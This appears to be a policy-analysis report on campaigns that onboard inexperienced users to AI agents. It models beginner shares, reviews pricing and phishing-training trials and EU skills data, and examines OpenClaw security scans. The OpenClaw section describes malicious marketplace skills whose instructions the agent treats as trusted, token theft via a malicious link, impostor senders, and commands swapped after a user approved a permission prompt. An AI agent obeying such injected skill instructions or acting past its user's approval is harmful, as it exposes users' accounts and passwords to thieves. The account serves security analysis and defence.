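The factor (1 − F) is the share of people still to adopt. The term p is the rate at which they adopt because of outside influences such as advertising. The term qF is the rate at which they adopt through word of mouth or imitation, and it grows as the product spreads. Typical values are about 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 a year for q, so most people adopt because others have.

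A campaign mostly raises p. *Innovation Diffusion* (Muller and Peres, 2022), a history of this research, describes work from 1983 that treated p as something a company controls through advertising. With the typical values above, about 3.6% of eventual adopters have the product after one year, and sales peak after about 6.2 years. If a campaign doubles p, the same people adopt earlier, so 7.0% have the product after one year and sales peak after about 4.2 years.

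Campaigns can also change the other terms in the equation. People see or read about a queue outside Tencent's headquarters, which probably raises q. Giving the product to a chosen group at the start raises F directly. An agent that works by phone call could increase the number of people who would ever adopt one, which is fixed in the basic model.

The model also explains why companies tend to give products away early. According to Muller and Peres, the first users are worth more to a company than later ones because they start longer chains of word of mouth. One study they cite found that subsidising these users paid off even when production costs later fell to a tenth of their original level. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to push adoption hardest when a product is new and almost nobody has experience with it.

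The basic model can show how the number of users changes and, with one more assumption, how many of them are beginners. It treats all potential adopters as alike, so it cannot show whether a campaign changes who adopts.

### What share of users are beginners?

Suppose it takes a time T to become competent at supervising an agent, and nobody quits. Then everyone who is competent today was already a user at time T ago. If there are N(t) users now and there were N(t − T) then, the share of beginners is

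1 − N(t − T) / N(t).

When the number of users grows exponentially at rate g, N(t) is proportional to e^(gt). The ratio N(t − T) / N(t) is then e^(−gT), and the share of beginners is

1 − e^(−gT).

This share depends only on the growth rate g multiplied by the learning time T, so halving either one has the same effect.

Suppose T is three months. If the number of users doubles every month, there were one-eighth as many users three months ago, so 87.5% of today's users are beginners. If it doubles every year, about 16% are. With the six months assumed in the earlier illustration of premise 3, the figures would be about 98% and 29%. The share of beginners depends heavily on T, which surely differs between a managed agent that books restaurants and a self-hosted one with access to a whole laptop.

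Exponential growth can't last, because a product eventually runs out of new users. A logistic curve is more realistic. Its growth is almost exponential at first, adds the most users per month around the midpoint, when half of the eventual users have joined, and then levels off. The table uses a logistic curve with users initially doubling every month, and T is again three months.

| Time | Users, as a share of the eventual total | Beginners, as a share of current users | Beginners, as a share of the eventual total |
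|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before the midpoint | 1.5% | 87% | 1.3% |
| Midpoint | 50% | 78% | 39% |
| 3 months after | 89% | 44% | 39% |
| 6 months after | 98% | 10% | 10% |

Beginners fall from 78% of users to about 10% in six months, without any training or product changes. On these assumptions, a very fast campaign causes a severe but fairly brief shortage of experienced users.

Beginners' share of users is highest at the start, when there are few users and little total harm. The number of beginners peaks later, about six weeks after the midpoint, at 48% of all eventual users. By then their share of current users has fallen to about 65%. Anyone tracking only the share might conclude that things were improving when the number of beginners was at its highest.

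A campaign may not raise the share of beginners. In the Bass example, about 28% of users after one year have less than three months' experience, whether or not the campaign doubles p, because doubling p from the launch roughly doubles the numbers of both beginners and experienced users. But if an agent has 1 million experienced users and a campaign brings in another million within a few days, half of its users are then beginners.

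Pickle is so new that, if competence takes three months, all its users are still beginners unless they practised on another agent. The same will be true of AI for All when it launches this month. Slower growth would reduce the number of beginners in those first weeks, but not their share of users.

### Dropouts and skills that go out of date

The calculation above assumes that nobody quits. If people do quit, the share of beginners is higher for the same growth in total users, because newcomers replace some of the experienced users. If users leave at a constant rate c, regardless of how long they have had the product, the share becomes 1 − e^(−(g + c)T).

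If 20% of users leave each month and newcomers exactly replace them, the total stays flat, yet about 49% of users have less than three months' experience. Rogers cites a study of Wisconsin farmers that found a similar pattern. In any given year, about as many people gave up an innovation as adopted it for the first time. A flat user count is therefore not good evidence that most users are experienced. Researchers need to know how long each person has been a user.

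Quitting can have some safety benefits. The figures from Ohio suggest that the people a late campaign brings in are the most likely to leave, and those who leave because they find an agent confusing may be the ones who would have supervised it worst. But they are safe only if they also revoke the agent's access. A self-hosted agent on a forgotten server can keep running, still connected to an email account, with nobody supervising it. People who come back after a break are also hard to count, since they may remember some of what they learned.

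Skills can also go out of date while people keep using the product. Suppose a major redesign every six months changes the settings and permission prompts so much that users need three months to relearn them. Then even someone who has had the agent for years is a beginner half of the time. If relearning takes three weeks, that falls to about 12% of the time. If redesigns come faster than people can relearn, everyone remains a beginner, and the shortage of experience would not go away by itself even after growth has stopped.

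Rogers's three kinds of knowledge go out of date at different speeds. The location of a menu can change overnight, but the reasons to give an agent narrow access, and to close the program rather than type "stop", will probably still hold after many redesigns and even a switch to another company's agent. Rogers similarly thinks that principles knowledge helps people judge later innovations. Lessons on principles take longer, but they may be more worthwhile when products change quickly.

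### Does free access attract careless users?

A common argument is that people don't value what they get for free. If so, giving agents away would bring in users who take less care than paying customers. Charging a price might lead to more use in two ways. It could keep out people who don't much want the product, which economists call a *screening effect*. Or paying could make the same person use the product more to avoid wasting the money, which is a *sunk-cost effect*. Ordinary sales data can't separate the two effects, because in both cases people who paid more use the product more.

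*Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2010) reports a field experiment in Lusaka, Zambia, that separated the two effects. Marketers went door to door and offered about 1,000 households a bottle of Clorin, a chlorine solution that makes water safe to drink. Each household's offer price was chosen at random, between 300 and 800 kwacha (800 kwacha was then about $0.25). Households that agreed to buy then opened a sealed envelope with a surprise discount, also chosen at random, and 40% of the discounts made the bottle free. About two weeks later, surveyors tested the households' stored water for chlorine.

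The envelope let Ashraf and colleagues compare households that had agreed to different prices but paid the same amount. Those that had agreed to more were more likely to have treated their water, which is a screening effect. A second comparison, of households that had agreed to the same price but paid different amounts, showed that paying more did not make people use Clorin more. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, puts the screening effect at 4% more use among buyers for each 10% rise in the offer price. It also reports no evidence that higher prices kept out poorer or less educated households. Total use still fell as the price rose, because fewer people bought Clorin.

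*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) reports different results from Kenya. Cohen and Dupas randomly assigned 16 prenatal clinics to give pregnant women insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria, for free or to sell them at one of three prices, up to $0.60. Some of the women who agreed to buy a net also got a surprise discount. A few months later, researchers visited a sample of the women at home to see whether they were using the nets.

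Cohen and Dupas found that raising the price of a net from zero to $0.60 cut the share of women who took one by about 60 percentage points. Women who got a net for free were no less likely to use it than women who had paid, and more than 90% of both groups still had theirs. There was also no significant sunk-cost effect. Charging clearly reduced the number of women protected, but the estimates of use among buyers are much less precise. Few women bought nets at the higher prices, so the study could have missed a modest screening effect.

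If AI agents are like Clorin, free access will attract some people who want an agent less and use it less. They would probably be less exposed than keen users, provided they don't connect accounts and then forget about them. If agents are more like bed nets, people who sign up only because the agent is free will use it as much as paying customers do. A campaign would then add many active users, all of whom need to supervise their agents, and a small fee would mostly keep out people who would have made good use of one.

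Paying did not reliably change how the same person behaved in any of the experiments, so charging Doreen £5 is unlikely to make her supervise more diligently.

Both studies are limited as evidence about AI agents. They measured whether people used the product, and people can use an agent often without using it carefully. Both products were also familiar. Nearly 80% of the Lusaka households had used Clorin before, so they could predict fairly well whether they would use another bottle. Cohen and Dupas say their results don't settle how to price unfamiliar health products. Many people offered a free agent in 2026 have never used one, so their willingness to pay may reflect their income or excitement more than their future behaviour. The Zambian marketers always asked for some money in their first offer, so their experiment doesn't show who comes forward when a product is free from the start.

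A company could run a fairly simple, direct test by offering an agent at random prices, including free, and later planting a harmless mistake in a permission prompt, such as the wrong date on a ticket. If the people who signed up for free caught the mistake as often as those who had agreed to pay, there would be little reason to think that free access attracts careless users.

### AI literacy and interest in AI

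Even without a campaign, the people most interested in AI may be those who know least about it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this pattern in cross-country data and six further studies, though people in four surveys expected the opposite. According to ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, literacy here means objective knowledge about AI, and receptivity means interest in having AI do tasks.

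Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. This seemed to explain why they were more receptive to AI. Differences in beliefs about AI's capability, its ethics or its effect on humanity did not. The link between literacy and receptivity depended on the kind of task, and Tully and colleagues tie it to tasks that people think require human qualities. It may therefore be weaker for booking a train and stronger for an agent that makes phone calls in a natural voice, as Pickle does.

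This seems to contradict Rogers, who found that early adopters have more education, but being interested in a product is different from adopting it. Most of the innovations Rogers studied cost money or took effort to master, so a poorly informed enthusiast could easily fail to adopt one. OpenClaw was similar before the installation events. Free access and set-up help remove these obstacles. If the people these obstacles held back were disproportionately those who found AI magical, a campaign would bring in more users with little knowledge of AI, as premise 1 requires. This explanation fits both sets of findings, but neither line of research tested it.

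AI literacy also differs from skill at supervision. Someone who knows how a language model is trained may still approve an agent's requests without reading them, and a careful bookkeeper who knows nothing about AI may check every payment. The finding therefore gives some support to the idea that enthusiasm and knowledge don't go together, but much less to the idea that enthusiasts supervise agents badly.

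Tully and colleagues conclude that explaining AI could make it less appealing, and that companies may benefit from targeting consumers who know less about it. The journal publisher's summary, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), adds that stressing AI's "magic" may lead people to overestimate what it can do. Teaching users why agents fail might therefore improve their supervision but reduce sign-ups. A South Korean official has suggested that a company's place in a government programme could depend on its user numbers, which would give the company a reason to leave out such teaching.

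## How fast digital skills grow, and whether training helps

According to Premise 3, skill at supervising agents grows more slowly than the number of users. Official surveys measure general digital skills, but not yet this one. In autumn 2026, several European statistics offices published figures on how quickly AI use is growing. Together, these sources give a rough idea of both growth rates, although the two rates are hard to compare.

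### From counting access to measuring skill

Early research on the digital divide mostly counted who was online. Hargittai (2002) argued in *Second-Level Digital Divide* that this count becomes less useful as more people go online, because they differ so much in what they can do there. She asked a random sample of internet users from a suburban American county to find various things on the web. Not everyone succeeded, and the time they took varied widely. Older users tended to do worse and experienced users better, while gender explained little.

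The link with experience fits the idea that people learn a technology by using it. But Hargittai compared different people, so those who were already good with computers may also have gone online sooner. Age is a poor guide to any one person's skill. Hargittai, Piper and Morris, in *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, found considerable variation in know-how among older Americans.

The Dutch researchers Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk divide internet skills into four types. Operational skills are for working the controls, formal skills for navigating menus and links, information skills for finding and judging information, and strategic skills for using the internet to reach a goal. Doreen may need only operational skills to start using her agent, but she needs all four to supervise it. She has to press the right button, find the permission settings again a week later, judge whether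 the message "ticket booked" is true, and decide whether to give the errand to an agent at all.

DigComp is the European Commission's list of digital skills. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, published the latest version, DigComp 3.0, on 27 November 2025. It describes 21 competences, and AI now features in all of them, according to CEPIS's *DigComp 3.0 Launches*. DigComp is a framework for designing courses and tests, so it doesn't measure how many people have these competences.

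The EU measures digital skills with a survey-based Digital Skills Indicator, which Eurostat describes in *Skills for the digital age* (2024). Respondents report what they have done recently in five areas: information, communication, content creation, problem-solving and safety. Eurostat counts anyone who has done at least one activity in every area as having "at least basic" digital skills. It assumes that people who did something know how to do it, so a person who changed a software setting badly still gets credit for it.

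The table matches Doreen's five supervision tasks to the closest activities in the indicator.

| Supervision task | Closest activity | What the activity leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the agent | Changing software settings | Choosing a safe device and account, and deciding who can give the agent orders |
| Grant access | Managing access to personal data | Working out the least access a task needs, and setting a spending limit |
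| Approve actions | Fact-checking, loosely | Noticing that a prompt doesn't match the request, even after forty prompts |
| Stop the agent | None | Knowing that a typed "stop" can fail and that closing the program works |
| Check the work and revoke access | Fact-checking, and managing access to personal data | Comparing the agent's report with the card statement and the sent folder |

The weakest matches are for approving and stopping, which Doreen does while the agent is working. Ordinary software rarely requires either, since it usually acts only when the user clicks. DigComp 3.0 may lead to better survey questions, but the latest EU-wide figures are for 2025, and most countries completed that year's survey months before the new version came out.

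### Digital skills grow by a few points a year

In 2021, 53.9% of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills. By 2025 the share was 60.4%, according to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). That is a rise of about 1.6 percentage points a year. The European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026 country report* (2026) on Malta gives the EU share in 2023 as 55.6%, so the rise sped up from 0.8 points a year before 2023 to 2.4 points a year afterwards. Figures from before 2021 are hard to compare with these because Eurostat revised the indicator that year.

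The EU wants 80% of people to have basic digital skills by 2030. The Commission expects to reach that target in 2037, and EPR's *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report Shows Progress* forecasts 68.5% for 2030. Both projections match a straight line through the 2021 and 2025 figures. At the faster pace of the last two years, the EU would reach 80% in about 2033. Even that would take years, while Pickle went from no users to hundreds of thousands in weeks.

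Digital skills vary widely by education and age. In 2023, 80% of people with a high level of formal education had at least basic skills, compared with 34% of those with little or none. By 2025 the share in the less educated group had risen to 37.6%, a smaller gain than in the population as a whole. That year, 74.6% of people aged 16 to 24 had basic skills, compared with 42.6% of those aged 55 to 74.

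Years of internet use haven't closed these gaps. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 93% of people in the EU went online every week in 2025, while 40% lacked basic digital skills. *The digital divide in later life* (Romano, 2026) found that internet use among people aged 65 to 74 rose significantly between 2013 and 2025, but large disparities remained. This is some evidence for the more worrying version of premise 3, in which many users never learn, however long they have the product. The evidence is limited because someone can use email safely for twenty years without opening a spreadsheet or editing a photo.

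### AI use grows much faster

Eurostat first asked about AI in 2025, so there is no earlier EU series to compare with the skills figures. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) found that 33% of people had used generative AI in the previous three months. Among those aged 65 to 74, the share was only 7%. National statistics offices have since published figures for 2026:

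| Country | Group surveyed | Used AI, 2025 | Used AI, 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Ages 16–74 | 37.9% | 54.8% | +16.9 |
| Norway | Ages 16–79 | 54% | 69% | +15 |
| Finland | Ages 16–89 | 41% | 58% | +17 |
| Latvia | Internet users | 35.1% | 58.2% | +23.1 |

These come from INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026) for Spain, NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026) for Norway, Tilastokeskus's *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026) for Finland, and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026) for Latvia.

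Older people are taking up AI too. In Latvia, AI use among internet users aged 65 to 74 rose from 5.7% to 18.4% in a year, and among those aged 55 to 64 it rose from 12.1% to 36.8%. In Finland, it rose from 4% to just over 10% among people aged 75 to 89. This matters for premise 1 because, if older people are taking up AI this quickly anyway, we can't credit a campaign with every older user it signs up.

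The cleanest comparison comes from Spain, where INE measured AI use and digital skills in the same survey. AI use rose by 16.9 percentage points, while the share of people with at least basic digital skills rose by 4.4 points, to 70.9%. For several reasons, these figures don't show that AI use is growing almost four times as fast as skill.

The measures of AI use and basic digital skills have very different thresholds. Asking a chatbot one question in three months makes someone an AI user, while having basic skills requires an activity in each of five areas. AI tools are also new and spreading fast, whereas most Spaniards who find digital skills easy to pick up probably had them already. The skills indicator is also partly a measure of adoption, since it counts what people do. It can rise because more people start shopping online, without anyone becoming more careful.

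The most important reason is that the two percentages don't show whether the same people use AI and lack skills. In 2026, 29.1% of Spaniards in this age group lacked basic digital skills, so unskilled AI users could make up at most 29.1% of the group, compared with 33.5% in 2025. Every AI user in both years could also have had basic skills. The number of unskilled AI users may therefore have risen sharply or even fallen. A breakdown of AI users by skill level would show which happened.

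In Latvia, only 26.9% of internet users check whether information they see online is true. Even if all of them also use AI, more than half of the country's AI users don't check. That share may overstate the problem for agents, because someone who never checks a news story might look very carefully at a train ticket they have paid for.

All these surveys also count any use of AI, and most of that use probably involves chatbots, which need little supervision. The surveys show that many people might soon try an agent, but not how many have one.

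### What phishing training achieves

If skills grow slowly on their own, training might speed them up. No published trial seems to have taught ordinary people to supervise an agent and then tested whether they did it better. The nearest good evidence comes from research on phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy to get the reader to click a link or give away a password. As with a permission prompt, a busy person reads a short text and has to decide quickly.

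*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and, over eight months in 2023, sent everyone one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link landed on a training page, which was either general or tailored to that email, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. In the control group, they saw only an error message.

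Training helped slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, about 12% of the time instead of 14%. The choice of email made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

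One reason for the small effect is that few people took in the training. Only those who clicked saw it, and more than half of the visits to the training page lasted under ten seconds. Employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of the sessions. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues warn that people who finish may be more careful to begin with. Among people who completed the plain-text version, those who had more training were more likely to click later.

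Compulsory courses avoid the problem of people closing the page. Every employee also had to take a security course once a year, and on average about 84% were up to date. Yet people who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue, having last taken it more than a year before. This part of the study wasn't randomised, since employees took the course at different times for ordinary administrative reasons. But if the course had a large effect that wore off, people who had just taken it should have clicked noticeably less often. The course could also have had a large effect that never wore off, but that would be hard to reconcile with other research on how quickly people forget such training.

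That research mostly tested knowledge. Ho and colleagues review studies in which people scored higher on security quizzes right after training, but did no better than before within four or five months. In another study, the improvement was gone after one month. Even while people remember the right answers, they may not click less.

Other randomised trials of phishing training aren't much more encouraging. In the largest, which followed 14,000 employees of one organisation for 15 months, those who got training after clicking did worse than those who got none. The same researchers later ran a smaller trial in which training reduced clicks slightly, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reminder that phishing exists rather than from the lesson.

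Training might work better on agents' permission prompts than on phishing emails, because most prompts aren't designed to fool people. Doreen also knows what she asked for, so she can compare the prompt with that. But someone who sees forty prompts a week can develop approval fatigue, which an employee can't get from one fake email a month. I expect the effect of wording to carry over to prompts fairly well. If wording can move the click rate on phishing emails from 2% to 31%, a developer who rewrites a confusing prompt may prevent more mistakes than a course would.

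Some supervision tasks also look more teachable than others. Spotting a bad email takes attention every time, and attention seems hard to train. Setting a spending cap takes a few minutes once, and the cap keeps working after the user has forgotten the lesson. A short course that got people to set a cap during the lesson could therefore do some good even if they later forgot everything else. A trial could easily check this by looking at people's settings and testing whether they notice a harmless error planted in a prompt, one week after the course and again six months later.

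### Free access after a course

Malta's campaign requires people to take a course first, unlike the campaigns in China and South Korea described earlier. The Government of Malta (2026) announced in May that anyone who completes a course of about two hours will get a free year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot. They can then take optional modules for their line of work.

People have to finish the course to get ChatGPT Plus, although OpenAI announced the programme as a partnership to bring it to all Maltese citizens. *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, from MDIA, the government agency that runs the programme, describes it as open to citizens and residents who have an electronic ID. The University of Malta wrote the course, which aims to teach people to use AI "safely, ethically, and effectively". That could include how to limit an agent's access and stop it, or only that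 people shouldn't trust everything a chatbot writes. It is also unclear how many people have completed the course.

The reward, a year of a paid product, gives people a good reason to sit through two hours of training. This fixes one of the problems at UC San Diego Health, where people had no reason to stay on the training page. But people who want the subscription only have to finish the course, not learn from it, so a high completion rate would be weak evidence that the course works. Completion was also high at the hospital, where about 84% of employees were up to date with their annual course. The subscription lasts a year, but what people learn from security training seems to fade within months, and the product may have changed by then too. A ten-minute refresher halfway through the year, or when someone first connects a payment card, would probably help more than a longer course at the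 start.

A two-hour course also affects who signs up, because it is likely to put off people who find online courses difficult. In Malta, 91.5% of people aged 16 to 24 have at least basic digital skills, compared with 34.1% of those aged 55 to 74 and 27% of those with little or no formal education. The European Commission found that Malta's existing programmes still struggle to engage the last two groups. If the same people skip the AI course, those who get the free subscription will be better prepared than the average newcomer, partly because the least prepared stayed away. That would make the programme safer, but it would leave out people the programme was meant to include. South Korea's phone service for older people would reach those who could never finish an online course, but it would teach them nothing about supervision.

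Malta could evaluate its own programme at little cost. If more people apply than it can enrol at once, it could set the order by lottery and compare those who have taken the course with those still waiting. Comparing people who finished with people who dropped out would be much less informative, for the same reason that the 19% figure is hard to interpret.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

EU law requires some organisations to teach people about AI, but it does little for the general public. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies that provide AI systems, or use them in their work, to ensure that their staff and others who operate the systems for them had adequate AI competence. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal to replace this duty with encouragement.

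The final amending law, a compromise, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform KI-Campus, explains that companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

Given the phishing results, no employer could honestly promise that a course will make everyone competent, so dropping the guarantee is understandable. But a company can now comply by offering training that changes nothing, and the duty gives it little reason to check whether the training works. A duty to test the outcome, for instance by occasionally checking whether staff catch a planted error, would have been more useful than either version.

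The bigger limitation for mass onboarding campaigns is that the duty doesn't cover customers. If Doreen still worked in an office and her employer gave her an agent, the employer would have to do something about her AI literacy. But she is a retired customer using an agent at home. Article 4 doesn't require the company to teach her anything, because she is neither an employee nor acting on the company's behalf. During the negotiations, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* said the Commission and national governments should support AI literacy in the wider population. That support would have to come from programmes like Malta's.

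## Misconfiguration: the evidence from OpenClaw

OpenClaw is self-hosted, so untrained users have more chances to make a set-up mistake than they would with a managed agent. Its problems are also unusually well documented. Since January 2026, security companies have scanned the internet for OpenClaw installations that strangers can reach, and researchers have reported hundreds of flaws in the software.

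### How an installation becomes exposed

OpenClaw is built around a program called the gateway. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that messages from the user's chat apps and commands to the computer both pass through the gateway. Anyone who controls it can therefore use whatever the agent can use. The gateway also provides a control panel, a web page where the user changes settings and talks to the agent.

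According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway on an ordinary computer accepts connections only from that computer by default. In a container, a sealed package in which software often runs on servers, the default is to accept connections from the whole network, because otherwise nothing outside the container could reach the gateway. On a rented server without a firewall, this can make the gateway reachable from anywhere on the internet.

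Many people open the gateway on purpose because they want to use their agent away from home. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how this goes wrong. A user rents a cheap server and picks the option that opens the gateway to the network. The control panel then shows an error because the connection isn't secure. The error message recommends safer ways to connect, but it also mentions a setting that turns off the check on which device is connecting, and a frustrated user turns that setting on. The gateway still requires a password or token (a long password that software generates), but Cruz found that it accepted the letter "a".

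Other users install a reverse proxy, which passes requests from the internet to the gateway. The gateway then treats every visitor as a local user and may not ask for a password. This mistake is more dangerous, but Cruz thinks the extra setup puts off less experienced users. If so, people with some technical skill may create worse exposures than beginners.

An intruder can read the agent's stored keys, which are passwords that let software use an account. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) note in *ASTELD* that OpenClaw stores these keys without encryption. Bruneau, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, lists web requests in which attackers try to fetch OpenClaw's file of secrets by name.

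VentureBeat reports that on 22 February a criminal offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The main selling point was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, whose unencrypted files included private conversations and the keys to a trading account. It is unclear how the seller got in, so the case shows how much an intruder can gain from an agent, but not whether OpenClaw provided the way in.

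Attackers can also get in through add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. A skill contains written instructions that the agent treats as coming from a trusted source. Li and colleagues report that anyone with a week-old account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. An early audit by Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. Some showed a fake error message with instructions to fix it by pasting in a command, which installed password-stealing software.

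### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories (notices that describe a software flaw) for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. That is more than six a day, although a single update can fix many flaws. The gateway accounted for 121 of the advisories and the links to messaging apps for another 119.

The total of 470 advisories partly reflects how much attention OpenClaw attracted. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, and famous projects draw more researchers than obscure ones. The total also depends on the counting rules. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories by April. The total therefore doesn't show that OpenClaw is more dangerous than software nobody has examined, but anyone who installed it in January and never updated it was soon running a program with many publicly described security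 holes.

One of the best-known flaws is catalogued publicly as CVE-2026-25253. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) explain in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that a victim only had to click a malicious link for the attacker to obtain the token for the victim's gateway and be able to run any command on the computer. Accounts differ on how the attacker obtained the token. Li and colleagues note that the attack worked even on a gateway that accepted connections only from its own computer. The victim's browser runs on that computer, so the gateway accepted its connections. The developers fixed the flaw in a version released in late January.

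### What the scans counted

Li and colleagues give three figures for late March: about 500,000 internet-facing installations, more than 30,000 with material security risks, and more than 15,000 that attackers could directly exploit. Only the first figure is from March, and the other two come from scans in late January and early February. VentureBeat had listed those older figures, undated, in the same table as the new one.

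A few other scans help trace the growth. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* covers a search by security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) and Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* report scans from later in January. The February figures come from the research behind SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, and the security company Penligent gives the totals.

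| Date | Count | What it measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Over 900 | Gateways found by the title of their control panel | Xcitium |
| 26–28 January | 635 | Control panels that anyone could reach | Modat |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Control panels found by title | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different installations seen at any time in 13 days | Cruz |
| 9 February | 42,900, of which 15,200 appeared vulnerable | Internet addresses with a control panel | Penligent |
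| 24 March | About 500,000 | Installations facing the internet, from a live search | VentureBeat |

The January figure has become more alarming as people have repeated it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that over 900 gateways had no authentication, so they let anyone in without a password. Xcitium says only that many of them lacked authentication. O'Reilly himself, quoted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), said that eight of the installations he examined by hand were completely open and the rest had varying levels of protection.

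Cruz's figure of 30,000 is a running total of reachable installations, so it includes servers that people tried for an afternoon and deleted. The scan did not separately measure the "material security risks" mentioned in the later version of the figure.

The largest number comes from a search that Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a security company, ran during an interview. He said the same search had found 230,000 installations a week earlier. His number is the hardest to interpret because VentureBeat doesn't give his search terms, so it is hard to tell how many results were duplicates, company servers or decoys. Researchers set up decoys, called honeypots, to observe attackers, and Modat found one even among its 635 control panels.

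An installation can be reachable without having been hijacked. Censys found that most of the installations it saw still required a token. The 15,200 "directly exploitable" installations appeared vulnerable from the outside, but nobody confirmed this by breaking into them. Exploiting at least one of the flaws, CVE-2026-25253, also requires the victim to open a malicious page.

There is much less evidence of actual break-ins. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations, less than 2% of those it found, to earlier breaches. These links don't show that OpenClaw caused the breaches, since a rented server's address may have previously belonged to another customer.

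Some installations have been hijacked, though. In *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*, Marr reported compromised installations at several cloud providers, and Cruz quotes researchers whose honeypot attracted its first probes within minutes. The scans also miss some victims. If Doreen installed a malicious skill on her laptop, her agent could send her passwords to a thief even if it wasn't reachable from the internet.

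### Which problems could a skilled user have avoided?

An installation can become unsafe because of faulty software, an unsafe default, or a user's mistake. The table lists the main problems by cause.

| Problem | Main cause | Could a skilled user have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious link gives an attacker the gateway's token | Faulty software | After the fix, by updating |
| A stranger imitates a sender whom the user has approved | Faulty software | Not reliably until a fix was available |
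| The permission prompt shows one command and the agent runs another | Faulty software | Not reliably until a fix was available |
| The gateway in a container listens to the whole network | Default | Yes, by changing the setting or adding a firewall |
| Commands run without permission prompts | Default | Yes, by turning prompts on |
| Keys are stored in plain text | Default | Partly, by giving the agent keys that can do little |
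| The user turns off a security check or chooses the password "a" | User error | Yes |
| The user installs a malicious skill | User error and poor vetting by ClawHub | Sometimes |

The second and third rows matter most for premise 2, which says that safe supervision takes skill that beginners lack. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's lists of approved senders often relied on details that people can change on the messaging app. A careful user could therefore approve only her own account, and her agent could still take orders from an impostor. Li and colleagues describe flaws that let an attacker replace a harmless command with another after the user had approved it, so reading every prompt carefully would not have helped.

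The 470 advisories are about software, so they can't show how many users made mistakes. Skill helps with such flaws mainly by getting people to update sooner. Yet even early users, who were probably more technical than the people who queued in March, seem to have updated unreliably. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a critique published on GitHub, notes that 78% of exposed installations were still running a version from before the software took the name OpenClaw on about 30 January. Cruz also saw installations under the previous name, Moltbot, keep increasing after the change, and could not explain why people were still installing an outdated version.

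The critique disputes SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw is open to the network "out of the box". According to OpenClaw's documentation, the claim is false for ordinary computers but true for containers. OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative and describes the container setting as a deliberate exception.

The default for permission prompts is harder to defend for beginners. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the developers intentionally let commands run on the user's own machine without approval prompts unless the user tightens the setting. The February critique describes the opposite, so the default may have changed or may depend on the set-up. An expert can accept this trade-off knowingly. Doreen would probably assume that an agent asks before it deletes something, so she wouldn't look for a setting that makes it ask.

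Many experienced users also fail to spot malicious skills. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that ran three scanners on each of 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged at all, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner and 0.69% by all three. If specialist tools disagree this much, neither Doreen nor a programmer can reliably judge a skill by reading its description. Installing very few skills is the safest choice, and a beginner can do that as easily as an expert.

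### Could ordinary users follow the official advice?

Zheng and colleagues report that China's network emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, issued an alert that OpenClaw posed serious security risks. The Chinese and Singaporean guidance described earlier amounts to keeping OpenClaw off a person's everyday computer. Microsoft's security team, cited by Li and colleagues, likewise recommended running it in a virtual machine and advised against connecting it to a person's main work or personal accounts.

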